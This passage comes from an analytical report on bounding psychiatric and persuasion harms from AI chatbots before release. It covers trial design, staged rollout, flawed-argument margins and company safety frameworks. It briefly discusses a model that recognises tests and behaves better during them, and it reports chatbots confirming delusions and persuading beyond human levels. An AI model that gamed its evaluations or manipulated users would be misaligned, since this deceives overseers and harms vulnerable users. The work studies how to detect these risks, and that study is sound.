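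The figures in the third column are too optimistic, because the last column shows that rates also change for reasons other than chance. The rise in referrals in England that The Independent reported came during the pandemic. Most of the rise among young people in Ontario came before ChatGPT existed, and the University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* says that the cause of the rise is unknown. Rates among Ontarians aged 21 to 50 fell by 33% to 62% over the same years.

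While chatbots were spreading, new diagnoses in the military fell from 62 to 49 per 100,000 service members a year. This rules out a large rise in diagnoses, but chatbots could still have added some cases. For example, if the rate would have fallen to 45 without them, they added 4 cases per 100,000 a year.

Suppose that 10% of England's 58 million people use the company's assistant. The company's claimed limit of 1 additional episode per 100,000 users a year would then allow 58 additional episodes a year. Even if all were psychosis, the number of people starting treatment would rise by only 0.4%. A detectable rise of 3% would require about 7 additional episodes per 100,000 users, and matching the pandemic rise of 29% would require about 64.

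Changes in counting can produce equally large swings. NHS England (2026) found that one of its mental health series was about 23% too high because it counted some referrals more than once. It decided to correct the figures from 2026–27 onward but leave earlier years unchanged. If the error was constant, the correction alone will make the series fall by about 19% at that point. Different kinds of records disagree by even more. *Are We Underestimating the Incidence of Psychotic Disorder?* (Anderson, Norman and colleagues, 2018) cites a rate of 55.6 per 100,000 from Ontario's health records and 12 to 13 from its early treatment programmes. An analyst who compared one source before release with the other afterwards could mistake this difference for a fourfold change in incidence.

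### Limits of forecasting before release

Better records would help with back-tests after release, but some obstacles to setting the bound in the first place would remain.

The cases Bergson and colleagues found suggest that a trial excluding people with a psychiatric history would miss many of those at risk. Recruiting more healthy volunteers would not solve this. Following vulnerable people who already use chatbots would help, but without random assignment it could not establish what caused their illness.

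Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users' psychotic ideations* describes a test in which the free version of ChatGPT had 43 times the odds of giving a worse-rated reply to messages with psychotic content than to ordinary messages. At least two newer versions had come out since the test. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. At that pace, a 12-month trial would span about five versions, and the company could not tell which of them the result applied to. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, so tests on new accounts can miss a problem that long-standing users have. Developers could reduce both problems by repeating short tests after each update, but they cannot speed up a year-long trial.

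People's habits change too. By 2025 many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier. A bound based on the earlier pattern of use would have missed much of this exposure. Adaptation can also protect people, as when viewers learned to dismiss AI advertisements. That protection may be temporary. A Republican strategist told NHPR that by 2028 viewers would not be able to tell such advertisements from ordinary ones. More data about today's users cannot show how people will use a product next year, but monitoring can reveal a change once it has begun.

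Trials need to be longer when the user and the model reinforce each other. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point. Suppose a user's conviction in a false idea starts at 1 unit and grows or shrinks by 5% a week. After four weeks it will be about 1.2 or 0.8 units, a difference that a short trial could easily miss. After a year it will be about 12.6 or 0.07. Real convictions cannot grow at a constant rate forever, but a four-week trial would not show where the growth stops. Case reports cannot replace longer trials, because many do not measure how intensely people used the chatbot, as *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* notes.

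A model might also recognise a test and behave better than it would with real users. If it recognises half of its tests and never fails those, a true failure rate of 2% will look like 1%. If it recognises 95% of them, the rate will look like 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting this bias. Replaying real conversations might make a test harder to recognise, and the company could compare the measured rate with the rate in a sample of conversations after release.

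Once everyone can use chatbots, researchers lose the unexposed comparison group they need to check a bound against later outcomes. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* reports that ChatGPT had 700 million users in July 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. Many users are also hard to identify. According to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults said in late 2025 that they had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and most had not disclosed it. If 20% of a supposedly unexposed group use the same assistant without the researchers' knowledge, a true excess of 1 episode per 100,000 will be measured as 0.8.

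The company can still make a partial comparison if it releases the assistant in stages. Suppose it gives the new version to 50 million randomly chosen users and keeps the other 50 million on the old one for three months. At a background rate of 25 per 100,000 a year, each group would have about 3,125 first episodes of psychosis in that time. If the counts were equal, the one-sided 95% bound on the excess would be 1.645 × √(2 × 3,125), or 130 episodes. That is 0.26 per 100,000 users in three months, or about 1 per 100,000 a year, close to the limit in the claim. The company would need health records for both groups. The comparison would cover only psychosis that appears within three months, and would not detect harm that both versions cause equally.

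## Choosing a margin and deciding on release

The staged comparison gave a 95% upper bound of about one additional episode per 100,000 users a year, but that bound could be wrong if hospitals missed cases or the code contained a mistake. Physicists have had to allow for such mistakes when showing in advance that an experiment would not destroy the world.

### Tested theory and natural experiments

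In 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report at Los Alamos on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. They compared the energy the reaction would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, even on extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, at a temperature that only bombs far larger than those then being considered could reach. The argument relied on well-tested laws of radiation.

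Particle colliders raised a similar worry, that a collision might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that physicists could point to a natural experiment, since cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe, many at much higher energies, and the Moon and the stars are still there. One analysis used this evidence to put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York below 2 in a billion per year.

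The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if such collisions did destroy planets, nobody would be left on those planets to observe it. Nobody noticed this gap in the argument until the collider had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for it in 2005 and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

The invented company has no tested theory of conversation, but it has a natural experiment, because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots. This evidence has a similar gap, since a survey of current users would miss people who became ill and stopped using the assistant. The evidence also applies to a new version only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old ones.

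### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and his co-authors point out that a safety report gives the risk only on the condition that its argument is sound. The full risk is

total risk = (risk if sound × chance of being sound) + (risk if flawed × chance of a flaw)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of disaster if it is, the total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. That is about 100 times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

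A lower stated risk would therefore hardly change the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw were each one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times as high as 10⁻⁴⁰.

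Serious flaws in scientific papers are much more common than one in a million. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The collider analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the analysis. A model can also be wrong because it leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7.

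*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that even if nobody can measure the chance of a flaw, risk managers often have to use rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated, but when the stated risk is close to zero, there is far more room for error above it than below it. The correction therefore matters most for rare harms. If a report put the risk at 10%, the same 1% chance of a flaw would barely change it.

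The formula also shows how often a 95% bound might fail. Suppose the company's argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and a bound based on a flawed argument fails half the time. The total chance of failure is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. Recruiting more participants could not bring this below 5%, because the possible flaw alone contributes 5%.

The company could add a margin based on how far earlier bounds fell short. Persuasion-trained chatbots exceeded the supposed 12-point ceiling by a factor of 1.3. The two one-session bounds in the companionship trial were too low by factors of 1.3 and 1.9, and Castle Bravo's yield exceeded the top of its predicted range by a factor of 1.9. Doubling each bound would have covered all four, but they are only a few known failures. For rare harms the margin should be much larger, since the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were often off by more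 than a factor of ten. The tenfold factor from drug trials can't replace this margin, because conversation has no agreed unit of dose.

Doubling the company's 26-point belief bound would give 52 points, which is too high to be very useful. The company would do better to make a flaw in its analysis less likely. A trial of the finished assistant would remove the need to project from smaller models, and a second team could repeat the analysis from the raw data. Ord and his co-authors also suggest assigning a "red team" to argue that the risk is real.

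A safety case is also stronger when it rests on independent arguments. In their 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and uncharged, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of being flawed, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three were flawed. The company cannot make the same calculation for three trials that all used paid volunteers, because they could share a flaw.

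### The thresholds now in force

A margin is useful only if there is a limit to compare it with. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and additional severe harm could reasonably result. The framework calls this level exploratory and does not specify how large a change, or in how many people, counts as substantial.

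A model that reached the level could still be released, but Google would have to add safeguards, write a safety case (an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and have an internal body approve it. That body may consider whether rival models are already as capable and less well protected, because the release would then add little risk. If every developer reasoned this way, each could judge the risk it added to be small while the total risk grew.

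Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was more effective at manipulation than material without AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and stayed below the alert threshold. Comparing each model only with the previous one gives weak protection. If each new model were 3% more manipulative than the last, trials might never detect the difference, but after ten models the effect would be 34% larger.

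A model can also stay below the threshold and still argue for extreme views, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the tests by Kowal and colleagues.

Google cleared a more recent model partly by inference from an earlier one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) explains that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached none of the framework's levels and that the new model had no meaningful new capabilities in those areas, so it was unlikely to reach them either. This inference is reasonable for skills such as hacking but less convincing for psychological effects, because a change in personality made the GPT-4o update of April 2025 dangerous.

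In October 2026, Google published a 217-page safety report on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. According to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model was approaching the company's levels for cyberattacks, biological weapons information and stealth, a list that did not include manipulation. thezvi adds that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement, which works only if those in charge take safety seriously. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* likewise criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

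OpenAI took persuasion off its list of tracked risks in April 2025. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the company would no longer assess this risk before release but would monitor for manipulation afterwards. Under its revised framework, OpenAI tracks only risks that meet several criteria, including severe harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion through rules on model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Those measures could stop an openly political client, but a slight slant in everyday answers would be hard to find after release, as the polling calculations showed.

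Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically cause such harm in trials, so they measure milder effects. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for each developer to define measurable risk tiers and include a safety margin, but lets the developer choose the numbers.

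In mental-health testing, the companies mostly assess their models' replies. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests before release. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon responded better on mental health than an earlier model did. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, which is different from confirming delusions. A version of the model often confirmed delusions in DelusionEval.

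| Rule or test | What it covers | Limit on the effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | Manipulation leading to severe harm | No number; internal judgement |
| EU AI Act | Manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | No number; regulators and courts judge |
| EU code of practice | Harmful manipulation by the most capable models | Each developer defines its own tiers |
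| OpenAI's framework | Persuasion no longer tracked | None before release |
| OpenAI's standard tests | Replies about emotional reliance and mental health | Scores for replies, with no limit on the number of people harmed |

The company's limit of one additional episode per 100,000 users is stricter in form than any of these rules, because later evidence could show that the company had exceeded it.

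### Staged release as a sequence of bounds

Developers already release some models in stages. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026), Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a limited group of people who defend computer systems. It planned to add trusted partners and then the public, improving the safeguards along the way. Google did this because of the model's hacking ability, but the company can use the same approach for psychological harm. It can use each stage to bound the risk, then calculate from that bound how many people the next stage might harm.

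The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n when none of n users falls ill, but a company sees only the cases that it detects. If it detects a share s of them, the chance that a user both falls ill and comes to its attention is the risk multiplied by s. The bound therefore becomes

risk ≤ 3/(n × s)

With 30,000 users and perfect detection, the bound is one in 10,000. If the company detects only 30% of cases, the bound rises to 3/9,000, or one in 3,000.

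The company can estimate s from illness that would have happened anyway. At a background rate of 25 per 100,000 a year, about 310 of the earlier version's 5 million users should have a first episode of psychosis in three months. If monitoring finds 94 of them, it detects about 30%. But if the true rate is 58 per 100,000, the upper end of the range, those 94 are only 13% of cases, and the bound for 30,000 users rises to about one in 1,300.

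The table assumes that the company detects 30% of cases and that each stage lasts one month. In the last row, the company compares a million users of the new version with a million who keep the old one, and detects the same number of cases in each group.

| Users of the new version | Result | Upper bound for one month | Cases this would allow in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No cases detected | 1 in 100 | 300 among 30,000 users |
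| 30,000 | No cases detected | 1 in 3,000 | 333 among 1 million users |
| 1 million | Same number as with the old version | 1.9 additional cases per 100,000 | About 1,900 among 100 million users |

The method has to change at the million-user stage because monitoring should detect about six background cases in a month. If it found none, the monitoring would most likely have failed.

These bounds apply to the next stage only if its users resemble the earlier ones. Security professionals are sensible first users for a model that might help hackers, but testing it on them reveals little about how the assistant affects a lonely teenager or a person with bipolar disorder. The company should therefore choose users at random for each stage, without excluding vulnerable people who already use the old version, and make sure those people can get help.

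Delayed harm loosens the bound, as poor detection does. If only 10% of the cases that will occur within a year appear in the first month, the company detects 30% of those, or 3% of the year's cases. The bound for the year is then 3/(30,000 × 0.03), or one in 300. Waiting longer between stages would tighten it. Following the first users for a year while later stages go ahead would also tighten it, but later users would be exposed before the first year's results came in.

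The company should write a stopping rule before each stage. For example, it could pause the 30,000-user stage as soon as it detects two cases. If the assistant were harmless, background illness would trigger this rule less than 2% of the time. If the assistant harmed one user in 3,000, it would cause about ten additional cases, and the company would pause the stage about 83% of the time. The company would still need to investigate a single case.

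The company should also fix the length of the stage in advance. If it keeps collecting data until the bound falls below its limit and then stops, it will sometimes approve a harmful product by chance. Good user ratings should not override the stopping rule, since users also liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw. Withdrawing a version can itself distress people attached to it, so the company should plan to return them to the old version and offer support.

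### Combining the company's bounds

The table collects the company's main bounds. The bounds for psychiatric harm assume that the trial or comparison gives the reassuring result described earlier, such as no cases of psychosis among 2,028 participants.

| Method | Value | Main assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human persuader in a text conversation | 9.9 points | AI has no advantage over people | Already broken: AI averaged 13.9 points |
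| Theory of a rational listener | On average, 1 million users brought to 50% belief in a false claim that they first gave a 1% chance | Users know how the assistant chooses its replies | A client's secret instructions |
| Trials projected to a stronger model | 26 points from one conversation | Training adds no more than the largest gain seen so far | A larger effect in longer conversations or another country |
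| Eight-week trial of covert argument | 2.3 points | The assistant is no more persuasive than the model tested | A larger effect from a newer model or on unfamiliar topics |
| Expert judgement | 60% of a trial effect remains in ordinary life | Estimates for a video advertisement also fit an assistant | A field experiment in which more remains |
| Four-week attachment trial | 1.3 million more users with signs of dependency | 8 million users seek companionship and react as participants did | Heavier or longer use |
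| Simulated users | 35,000 replies a week that confirm a delusion | Real users resemble simulated ones | A higher rate in real conversations |
| No psychosis in a four-week trial | 148,000 cases in four weeks | Participants are as vulnerable as users | Cases among people whom the trial excluded |
| Counting every first episode of psychosis among earlier users | 30 per 100,000 users a year | Researchers find every case, and the new version is no worse | Missed cases or a more sycophantic update |
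| Comparison of old and new versions, 50 million users each, 30% detection | 1.9 additional cases of psychosis per 100,000 users a year | Detection is equally good in both groups | Harm that appears after three months |

The company should discard the bounds whose assumptions have failed and use the smallest of the rest. Averaging the bounds would be a mistake, even where they share a unit. The average of the human ceiling and the trial projection is about 18 points, which is lower than the 22 points the company projected before allowing for a client's choice of topic, only because it includes a ceiling that AI has already passed. If two bounds on the same effect are both sound, the effect must lie below the smaller one, so averaging them also discards information. Picking the smallest of several 95% bounds lowers the confidence, so the company should choose its main method before seeing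 the results or set each bound at a higher confidence level.

A looser bound can still serve as a fallback in the flawed-argument formula. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its comparison of the old and new versions is sound. If the comparison is flawed, the new version still cannot have added more cases than its users had in total, which might be 30 per 100,000 a year. The expected number of additional cases is at most 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 30, or about 4.7 per 100,000 a year. This is also a weighted average, but the weights are the chances that the comparison is sound or flawed, and the looser bound applies only if it is flawed.

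That is nearly five times the company's limit, and it covers only psychosis that the new version adds to whatever the old one already causes. The company also can't make this comparison until 50 million people have the new version. Before then, its best bound for a year is 30 per 100,000, so it cannot show that a full release would meet its limit, but it can restrict how many people are at risk. At that rate, a stage with 1 million users would have at most 25 cases of psychosis a month from any cause, and the company has to decide before the stage starts whether it would accept that many.

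For the belief bound, a larger trial won't help if the company's limit is 5 points, because current models already exceed that limit when told to persuade. The company could instead refuse political clients, or make replies shorter and slower, as in the contests with experts. It would then have to repeat the trial with those restrictions in place and testers trying to get around them.
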